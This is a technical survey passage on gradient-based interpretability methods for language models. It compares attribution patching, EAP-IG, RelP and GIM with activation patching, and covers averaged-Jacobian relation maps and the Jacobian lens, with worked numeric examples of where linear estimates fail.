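A ranking of edges can be accurate even when the scores have large errors, because most edges have almost no effect. If an edge's true effect is 1 and the estimate is 2 or 0.5, the edge still ranks far above thousands of edges with effects near zero. On the IOI task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores larger than 0.25 in absolute value.

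The comparison also didn't require accurate estimates, because it counted an edge as correct if people had included it in an earlier circuit. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect. Hanna and colleagues show that overlap with a known circuit can be misleading. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the known IOI circuit and corrupted everything outside it. The circuit recovered none of the model's performance, while the equivalent circuit for another task, Greater-Than, recovered 51%.

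Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and then checking the top results with activation patching. With this approach, underrating an important component is a much more serious error than overrating an unimportant one. Activation patching exposes an overrated component with one extra forward pass, but nobody is likely to check a component that scored near zero.

### How important components get scores near zero

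Saturated attention is one cause of error in attribution patching. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector with each position's key vector and applying a softmax. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function σ(z) of its match with the query. Suppose z is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at z = 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.02 instead of 0.88.

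Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and multiplying the change by the gradient with respect to the weights, so they linearize only the rest of the model. In the example, the estimated drop in the weight becomes 0.88. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The linear estimate can also be inaccurate when a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, nearly cancels its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value.

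GradDrop, another fix from Kramár and colleagues, repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.0025. The final score is 0.093, which is nearly twice the true effect but high enough for someone to notice the component.

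Some evidence suggests that such cancellation happens in practice. Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons whose rankings GradDrop corrected most. In two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with a direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this explanation doesn't fit it.

Attribution patching is less accurate when a patch changes much of the residual stream. Nanda found that it approximated real patching well for attention heads and most layer outputs in GPT-2 small, but badly for whole residual streams and the first feed-forward block. This is partly because normalization rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a change is small only if it is small relative to the whole stream.

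For example, take a two-number stream x = (1, 0) and a layer that divides it by its length. Replacing x with (0, 1) lowers the first normalized number from 1 to 0. The gradient of that number at x is zero, because stretching x doesn't change it and turning x slightly changes it only at second order, so the linear estimate misses the entire effect. The estimate is nearly right for a small patch, since adding 0.1 to the second number of x lowers the first normalized number only to 0.995.

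Kramár and colleagues combined the attention correction and GradDrop in a method called AtP\* and tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to score the components and then find the most important ones by real patching. Plain attribution patching beat alternatives such as patching random subsets of components, and AtP\* improved on it. On a prompt pair about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention components came from the attention correction. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

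### EAP-IG

For a single activation, averaging the gradient along the line from a to a′ gives the exact effect of the patch, by completeness. But each point in the average needs a forward and a backward pass, so computing it takes more work than running the patch. Path averaging saves computation only if many activations can share the same runs.

Hanna and colleagues make this possible by moving the whole prompt from corrupted to clean. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), works as follows:

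1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save each component's output.
2. Mix the two prompts' token embeddings to make five inputs, which are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
3. Run the model on each mixture and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to every component's input.
4. For each edge, average the five gradients at v and multiply the result by the change in u's output, z′ᵤ − zᵤ.

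With one step, the method uses only the clean prompt and is the same as EAP. The KL divergence becomes usable with five steps because its gradient is generally nonzero at the four mixed inputs.

In EAP-IG, all the activations change together as the embeddings change, and they generally don't move in straight lines. An edge's score is therefore not an exact path average and doesn't give the exact effect of patching that edge alone, and completeness doesn't carry over from the embeddings to the edges inside the model.

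The test was whether the resulting circuits were faithful. Hanna and colleagues kept the edges in a circuit, corrupted all the others, and computed

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

Circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and real patching scores were compared on six tasks in GPT-2 small. A circuit scores 1 if it fully preserves the model's performance on the metric and 0 if it does no better than the model does on the corrupted prompt.

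EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's throughout, but the gain varied a lot between tasks. It was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than, where the model completes a range of years, and at least 0.2 at every circuit size on naming a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward block, which the other methods found. Averaging didn't help on IOI. With the logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while real patching quickly passed 0.8.

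### Better circuits without better estimates

Hanna and colleagues found only mixed evidence that these gains come from EAP-IG predicting the effects of patching more accurately. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the true effects than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges matched the true ranking less well than EAP's did. It matched better only for the top edges, up to about 50.

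Another possible reason is that the faithfulness test corrupts many edges at once. Let f(a, b) = a + b − ab, which is 1 if either a or b is 1. The clean values are a = b = 1 and the corrupted values are a = b = 0. Corrupting a alone leaves the output at 1, so real patching correctly measures no effect for a, and the gradient with respect to a at the clean point is also 0. The same is true of b. But a circuit that leaves out both has an output of 0.

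When a and b move together from 0 to 1, the slope in each is 1 − a, which averages 0.5 over the whole path and 0.4 over EAP-IG's five points. Both edges therefore get substantial scores, even though these are wrong as predictions of the effect of patching one edge alone. If such redundancy is common, averaging helps because it uses gradients from runs in which other parts of the model are already partly corrupted.

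This could also explain why EAP-IG sometimes beats the interventions it was designed to approximate. On a task where the model must name a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and neither circuit based on real patching did as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the circuit may perform well partly because it leaves out components that lower the model's performance.

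### How many gradients, and where

EAP-IG needs far fewer steps than integrated gradients usually does for images. Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits barely changed with more than three steps. They suggest this is because the clean and corrupted prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image, or because an accurate integral isn't important for finding a circuit.

They also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat this method only on subject–verb agreement. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) later chose the two-gradient version in *SAGE* because it takes less computation.

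The concave function from earlier, g(λ) = 2λ − λ², shows why two gradients can be enough. Here λ = 0 is clean, λ = 1 is corrupted, and the true change is 1.

| Where the gradients come from | λ | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| The clean end only, as in EAP | 0 | 2.0 |
| Two steps, as in EAP-IG | 0, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Five steps, as in EAP-IG | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Both ends | 0, 1 | 1.0 |
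| The midpoints of five steps | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.0 |

EAP-IG's points are closer to the clean end, so its estimate is still 20% too high after five steps. Using the midpoint of each step corrects this without extra runs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses midpoints with ten steps for this reason. With T steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T² at the midpoints and 1/T at the ends of the steps.

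Averaging the gradients at the two ends is exact for a quadratic curve but can be badly wrong for other shapes. If the metric follows σ(20(λ − 0.5)), it is nearly flat at both ends and rises by almost 1 near the middle. The end gradients average about 0.001, and the gradients at the five midpoints average 1.14.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the results don't depend on a single size. One of its measures is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1, so 0 is best. Random circuits score about 0.7.

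| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG | Real patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | not run |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | not run |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | not run |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | not run |

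Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average, but its advantage over EAP is narrow on this measure. EAP-IG was better than EAP in four of the eleven combinations of task and model, worse in three and tied in four. Without the result for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, EAP would have a slightly higher average.

Averaging helped more consistently for scoring whole components than for scoring edges. It improved ten of the eleven results, for example from 0.38 to 0.27 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Patching a component affects everything that uses its output, so curvature may matter more for components than for edges. Even so, circuits built from whole components were much less faithful than edge circuits of the same size.

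Real patching did poorly on Qwen-2.5 even though it has no approximation error. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it takes so long. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, and corrupting many edges together may have a different effect.

### Changing the backward pass

One can also change how backpropagation handles the nonlinear parts of the model, instead of averaging gradients from several runs. *RelP* (2025), short for relevance patching, does this with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes an output score backwards through a network using its own rules. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies each change in activation by a coefficient, but the coefficient comes from these rules instead of the ordinary gradient. The paper reports that RelP agrees more closely with activation patching than attribution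 patching does, and takes a similar amount of compute.

Some of these rules are closely related to path averages. Ancona and colleagues showed that one common form of relevance propagation replaces the slope of an activation function σ at x with σ(x)/x. If σ(0) = 0, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and x. The rule then takes a path average at each unit without extra runs, but the path starts at zero instead of the corrupted activation. For a rectifier, the ratio equals the ordinary slope.

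Many recent models have gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two numbers computed from the same input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version of RelP that halves the gradient through this product. Halving makes the estimate more accurate for removing a contribution but less accurate for changing it slightly. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the ordinary gradient predicts that setting both numbers to zero will lower the output by 12. The true drop is 6, which the halved gradient predicts correctly. If both numbers shrink by only 1%, the ordinary gradient is nearly exact and the halved one predicts about half the true change.

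*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces another set of changes, called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). One of them holds the normalization factor constant during the backward pass. In the earlier example, where (0, 1) replaces (1, 0), this gives the correct drop of 1, while the ordinary gradient gives 0. It can also introduce an error. Replacing (1, 0) with (3, 0) has no effect after normalization, but this change gives an estimated rise of 2.

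GIM also adjusts the softmax gradient to handle what the paper calls attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores of 4, 4 and 0, and the first two carry the same value, 1, while the third carries 0. The head's output is 0.991. Lowering one of the high scores mostly moves attention to the other high-scoring position, so the output's slope with respect to each high score is only 0.0045. If both scores fall to 0, the output drops by 0.324, nine times the linear estimate. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 in the backward pass flattens the attention weights and more than triples each slope.

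Patching either score alone also has little effect, so this correction addresses redundancy that activation patching misses too. The GIM paper reports state-of-the-art results on circuit localization and finds that each of its changes contributes to them. It says a deeper theoretical explanation of why the changes work is still needed.

### Gradient spectral analysis

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find circuits without corrupted prompts. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, differentiates with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. For each of 100 examples of a task, it averages the gradients from five paraphrases to reduce variation due to wording. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the 100 averages, separately for the attention heads and the feed-forward block in each layer.

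A component scores highly if it has a large share in these directions and the gradients in its part of the layer consistently point the same way across examples. The score ranks components but doesn't predict the result of any intervention. The method still needs a metric, which may compare the right answer with a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They corrupted the top-ranked attention heads and measured how quickly performance fell. The rankings did about as well as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. On IOI, the method's top ten heads all belonged to the known 26-head circuit, as did EAP-IG's.

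Simpler summaries of the same averaged gradients did worse. Ranking heads by the size of their gradients was little better than chance. Ranking them by how consistently their gradients pointed in one direction was no better than chance, and sometimes worse, on four of the six tasks shown. So averaging over paraphrases was not enough to produce a useful ranking.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the geometry of the gradients across examples, but the weighting also matters. Spectral Circuit Analysis counts all the directions it keeps equally, so a weak but recurring direction can affect the ranking as much as a dominant one. If it weighted each direction by the square of its strength, a head's share would be almost the same as its total squared gradient, the measure used in the size ranking that did poorly.

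### Is averaging necessary?

For edge circuits, the MIB results suggest that averaging is often unnecessary, since EAP matched or beat EAP-IG in seven of eleven cases. Averaging is still a useful default because it takes only a few extra runs, works with metrics whose gradient is zero at the clean prompt, and doesn't require knowing which part of the model is causing the error. However, it relies on mixed embeddings, which don't correspond to any real text.

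The more specific repairs use only real prompts, but each one corrects a particular source of error. Recomputing attention weights doesn't help with a curved feed-forward block, and holding the normalization factor constant doesn't help with saturated attention. These repairs can be combined with averaging, because a modified backward pass also works on mixed inputs.

Checking the top 100 edges in GPT-2 small by activation patching takes 100 forward passes per prompt pair, whichever method ranked them, compared with 32,491 for checking every edge. This gives the exact effect of patching each of the 100 edges alone. To find redundant edges like those in the either-or example, researchers also have to patch several edges together.

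## Averaging Jacobians over many inputs

Noise averages and path averages explain the output for one input. To learn what a language model does in general, researchers average whole Jacobians over many inputs. This gives a single matrix they can apply to new prompts.

### A linear map for one relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) studies how models complete statements such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Each fact links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet) through a relation (plays the instrument). The paper examines whether a single linear map can take the model from subject to object for every fact with the same relation.

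Let s be the residual stream at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer. Let F(s) be the last-layer residual stream from which the model predicts the object. Linearizing F at one example, sᵢ, gives

F(s) ≈ Jᵢs + (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ),

where Jᵢ is the Jacobian at that example. Hernandez and colleagues computed both terms for eight examples and averaged them:

W = (1/8) Σᵢ Jᵢ and b = (1/8) Σᵢ (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).

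Each prompt began with the other seven examples, which made the model more likely to name the object than to continue in some other way. The final map is βWs + b, where β is a scale factor.

They tested such maps on 47 relations covering facts, common sense, language and social stereotypes, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They kept only the subjects for which GPT-J gave the right object, and counted how often the map and the model predicted the same first token. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects.

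The map failed on some relations that GPT-J handles well. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The map did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode reliably in linear form at a single layer.

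The averaged Jacobian did better than a linear regression trained on eight subject–object pairs, but this comparison favours the Jacobian. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so eight pairs barely constrain the regression, while each Jacobian contains almost 17 million slopes.

To check that the model uses the directions in W, Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse of W to edit s. For example, to make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they would take the last-layer vector for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and calculate how s would have to change to produce it. Changing s this way made the new object the model's top prediction 81% of the time, on average across relations. That figure may be optimistic, because they chose the layer and the rank of the inverse for each relation to maximize it.

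The maps can often recover the true answer even when the prompt states a false one. When a prompt made a false claim twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeated it. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so 54% of the time.

### Why the map needs a scale factor

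Averaged over relations, the maps agreed with GPT-J on 43% of subjects with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. The averaged Jacobian therefore predicts changes that are in a useful direction but too small. Hernandez and colleagues measured the shortfall by moving s from one subject to another. The true change in output was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for countries' capitals.

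They attribute errors in magnitude to normalization. A layer that divides a two-number vector by its length again provides an example, now with one subject at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes the output by (−1, 1). The Jacobian at (1, 0) predicts a change of (0, 1), and the Jacobian at (0, 1) predicts (−1, 0). Their average predicts (−0.5, 0.5), which has the right direction but half the right size, so β = 2 corrects it exactly.

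Averaging over more subjects at these two points wouldn't remove the shortfall, because every Jacobian would still come from one end of the line. A path average would give the full change, since it includes the slopes in between. Saturation could cause a similar shortfall if the slopes are shallow at the subjects and the output rises steeply between them.

### Relations or shared properties

A map fitted to "plays the instrument" might encode that relation, or it might extract any instrument that the model associates with the subject. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The test used 79 relations, many chosen to overlap in meaning, and the score was how often a map predicted the correct object.

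Maps for similar relations were often interchangeable. Three of the relations link a personal characteristic, a university degree or an occupation to a gender. Each of the three maps scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted to characteristics. Maps also transferred between relations whose answers are countries, but not between relations with nothing in common. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract properties, such as gender or country, and don't encode specific relations.

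They trained their maps to predict the right object, however, rather than computing them from Jacobians, so an averaged Jacobian for the same relation might transfer differently. It is also hard to tell whether a map extracts a relation or only a property unless one subject has two answers of the same kind. For example, Turkey's capital is Ankara and its largest city is Istanbul, so a map that extracted only "Turkish city" would give the same answer for both relations.

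Arithmetic allows a test of this kind, because 13 gives different answers under "plus 6" and "minus 3". Christ and colleagues trained a small model that produces a map for any given relation. On arithmetic relations absent from its training data, its maps scored 0.96 on average. So linear maps can encode distinct relations, even if many maps for everyday facts don't.

The Jacobian's failures don't prove that the model encodes a relation nonlinearly, either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes (simple predictors that take a model's activations as input) on more examples per relation. The probes could recover the object's output embedding from the subject's residual stream, especially in the middle and late layers, although Hernandez and colleagues had reported a lack of such linear encoding. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used another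 kind of linear probe and also found that models encode relations largely linearly, especially verb tense. But a trained probe can pick up information that the model stores and never uses, whereas a Jacobian measures an effect on the model's later activations.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens extends the averaged Jacobian from single relations to text in general. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix for each layer ℓ:

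J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer stream at position t′. The average covers all source positions t, all target positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on one sequence and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
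2. Pick one coordinate of the final-layer stream and add up its values over all positions.
3. Backpropagate from this sum to get a gradient at every earlier layer and position.
4. At each layer, average the gradients over positions. The result is one row of that layer's matrix.
5. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the completed matrices over all the sequences.

Step 2 sums over the target positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If every pair of positions counts equally, summing makes the matrix 64.5 times as large for a 128-token sequence. This doesn't affect the readout, because the next step normalizes the vector's length.

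To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's own final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓh)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The output is a ranked list of tokens. Building the matrices takes a lot of computation: a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence, although software can run many of them together. After that, each readout needs only one extra matrix multiplication before the unembedding.

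Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many contexts to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from its use of the corresponding concept in one prompt. Suppose that strengthening the concept "big" raises the score of the word "big" by 1 in each of 100 contexts. In only one of them, where the prompt asks for an antonym, it also raises the score of "small" by 5. The Jacobian from that context would rank "small" above "big". Averaged over all 100 contexts, the increase is 1 for "big" and 0.05 for "small".

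Each vocabulary token has a J-lens vector at each layer, the corresponding row of W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as all combinations of a few of these vectors, typically at most 25, with nonnegative weights. They argue that J-space works like a mental workspace, holding concepts that the model can report and use in reasoning. The evidence that the lens finds such concepts comes from readouts and interventions, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

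### Finding unspoken intermediate concepts

Two older methods also turn intermediate activations into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the activation, which is the same as setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix. It works best in late layers, where the residual stream is already close to its final form. The tuned lens trains a linear map and a constant term for each layer to predict the model's final output.

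Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, which covered multi-step factual questions, word associations, questions in other languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. In each prompt, the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the model must first identify the animal as a spider.

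They applied each lens at one chosen position in the prompt. A lens recovered the concept at rank k if the concept appeared among its top k tokens at any layer. They combined the recovery rates for different values of k into one score, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step questions and associations, but substantial for the other four sets.

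The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the token after the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, which carries no information about the hidden concept, so a lens trained to predict the output tends to return the punctuation. On a question about the colour of Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

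The ranking reverses if the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens does best at every layer, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want to expose intermediate steps. The six prompt sets support that view, but they also favor the J-lens because every hidden concept is a single token. In a separate test with concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. For example, it could show only "phot" for "photosynthesis".

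### Removing and swapping concepts

A lens can display the right word without finding the direction the model uses. To test whether lens vectors match the directions the model uses, Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream along a concept's vector and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. On multi-step questions, removing J-lens vectors changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors.

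A large change shows that a direction matters, but not that it represents the intended concept. Swapping two concepts is a more specific test, because the answer should change to a particular new one. Suppose an activation contains 4 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector. A swap changes these amounts to 1 and 4 and leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. With "ant" in place of "spider", Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8".

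On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this made the expected new answer the top prediction 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than vectors from the other two lenses. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer, and that the "spider" vector doesn't work only because it already contains some of the answer "8".

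Swaps worked less well when the same vector was used for many different questions. For example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept's J-lens vector was weakly active. The model may represent such concepts in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

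These swaps show that J-lens vectors influence the output, but other directions representing the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore obtained concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which is its best approximation using 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

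They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before the model answered, they swapped its choice for another item in the same category. They counted the swap as a success if the new item was among the model's top five predictions.

A second experiment used 90 two-step questions. Each concept vector was an average of activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept in different ways, and the J-space part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance. Here, success required the new answer to be the top prediction.

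| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The naming results partly follow from how Gurnee and colleagues built the lens. They chose J-lens vectors for their effect on the model's words and then measured whether the model said the corresponding word. They also rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6% to 7% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so rescaling increases its size relative to the remainder almost fourfold. The 59% and 5% therefore measure how strongly each direction acts at equal size, not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

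The two-step questions provide better evidence for the lens, because the model has to use the swapped concept to reach a different word and never outputs the concept itself. The remainder has more effect here, at 28%. This falls to 6% when the researchers prevent the swap from changing the concept's J-space content in later layers, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through J-space.

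### How much averaging the lens needs

None of these results isolates the effect of averaging. The tuned lens also uses a large body of text but performs worse, so using many texts isn't enough by itself. Varying the number of sequences in the average tests the effect more directly.

Gurnee and colleagues built lenses by averaging Jacobians over 1 to 1,000 sequences. With as few as 10, the J-lens outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more sequences improved it only modestly. If the sequences are independent, going from 10 to 1,000 cuts the random error in the average by a factor of ten. The small improvement suggests that random error is already minor at 10 sequences, and that the remaining errors come mostly from using one fixed linear map or from concepts that don't match single tokens.

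This doesn't show that a single-point derivative would work almost as well. Even with one sequence, the lens averages over every pair of a source position and a later target, and a sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs. The pairs are far from independent because they share one text, but they include many different words and grammatical contexts. The sweep therefore compares thousands of derivatives with millions. A single-point test would have to build the lens from one source position and one target position.

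The relation maps come closer to such a test, since each example contributes one Jacobian between two positions. Hernandez and colleagues found that for most relations, performance began to level off after five examples. But in their procedure each prompt also contains all the other examples, so adding examples to the average also makes each prompt more informative. Averaging alone may therefore not explain the improvement up to five examples.

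The relation maps also show that an average over a narrow set of inputs can be useful. Every example has the same relation and the same kind of answer, so there is good reason to expect their Jacobians to be similar. Agreement with the model stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four wordings of the question about capital cities. The J-lens averages over unrelated texts, where there is less reason to expect similar Jacobians.

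### Effects on later tokens

The J-lens also differs from the logit lens by including an activation's effects on every later token in the sequence. The logit lens treats the activation as if it were about to produce the next token. After "Miles Davis", the next word is unlikely to be "trumpet", but the word may well appear later in the passage. A derivative that includes later positions can detect this connection, which a next-token readout may miss.

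Gurnee and colleagues tested variants of the lens to separate these effects. One includes only an activation's effect on the output at its own position, with attention between positions switched off. Another includes only effects on later positions. The researchers describe the variants' results as fairly consistent, but the same-position lens recovered hidden concepts only slightly better than the logit lens did. The same-position lens also averages over many contexts, so averaging can't account for all of the full lens's measured gain over the logit lens. Much of that gain therefore comes from including later tokens.

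The standard lens gives later tokens a lot of weight. Only 128 of the 8,256 pairs in a sequence, or 1.6%, have the same source and target position. Each of those pairs may have a larger effect than a typical pair with different positions, because the residual stream carries an activation forward directly at its own position.

The scoring method may understate the value of the same-position lens. A concept counts as recovered if it appears at any layer, so recovering it at an early layer doesn't raise the score. Many hidden concepts are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. A lens that works in earlier layers could help researchers find where a concept first appears, even if its overall score is about the same.

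### Outliers and attention

An average can look stable and still depend on a few extreme values. If the slope is 0.1 in 99 contexts and 50 in one, the mean is about 0.6 and the median is 0.1. Gurnee and colleagues found that their Jacobians were sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning a few were far larger than the rest. So they compared lenses that use the mean of each matrix entry across sequences with lenses that use the median.

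The choice made little difference, though the mean did slightly better at recovering hidden concepts when the lens targeted the second-to-last layer, the standard setting for Sonnet 4.5. Including the last layer sometimes added noise, perhaps because that layer specializes in adjusting the next-token prediction. Leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, or positions just before punctuation, did not meaningfully improve the results. These checks make it unlikely that a few extreme sequences produce the main results.

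Another variant holds attention patterns fixed by blocking gradients through the queries and keys. The ordinary Jacobian counts changes in both the information that attention heads move and the positions they attend to, whereas this variant counts only changes in the information. Holding the patterns fixed sometimes increased the effect of removing a concept's vector. One possible reason is that changes in attention depend heavily on the particular text, so their derivatives add more noise than useful signal to the average.

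### Why the lens fails in early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens returns mostly uninterpretable words. Its vectors in these layers lie close to a small subspace, so different tokens have similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the early layers may not yet contain concepts the model could put into words, or may contain them in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't detect.

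An experiment that doesn't use the lens also suggests that something changes at this depth. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the residual stream changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, it switched sharply from one country to the other. The sharp switching starts close to where the lens becomes readable, but the experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no verbalizable concepts.

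Distance between layers could explain the failure without any such change in the model. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an averaged Jacobian is informative only where the Jacobians from different prompts agree. They measured how this agreement fades over distance in Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. On a scale where the identity matrix scores 1, the averaged Jacobian scored 1.24 across a single layer. Across more than one full pass, it scored between 0.13 and 0.3, because effects that differed between prompts had cancelled.

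A few directions can survive this cancellation. Wang and Reid used an averaged Jacobian spanning 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. The Jacobian's top prediction matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. Even so, when the prompt asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it recovered "Italy", a word that didn't appear in the prompt. This is only one example, but it shows that a matrix can approximate the model poorly overall and still preserve a particular concept.

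The lens can also miss concepts that are present, as it did in Ouro. A lens aimed at the model's final output returned punctuation throughout the first three passes. When Wang and Reid aimed separate lenses at the end of each pass, they found meaningful words from the second pass onwards. The first lens had failed because its averaged Jacobian could not carry those concepts from one pass to the next. Ouro's training makes the end of each pass unusual, so the lens may fail at early layers of an ordinary transformer for a different reason. Still, an unreadable result from the J-lens is not good evidence that a layer contains nothing the model could put into words.

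## What a population average of Jacobians computes

The J-lens finds hidden concepts, and its vectors can change a model's answers, but neither result explains what the averaged matrix represents. Two papers offer mathematical accounts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) treats the matrix as an approximation to the best linear predictor of the model's later activations. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) treats it as a filter that keeps effects that are large and consistent across contexts.

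### The average as a regression slope

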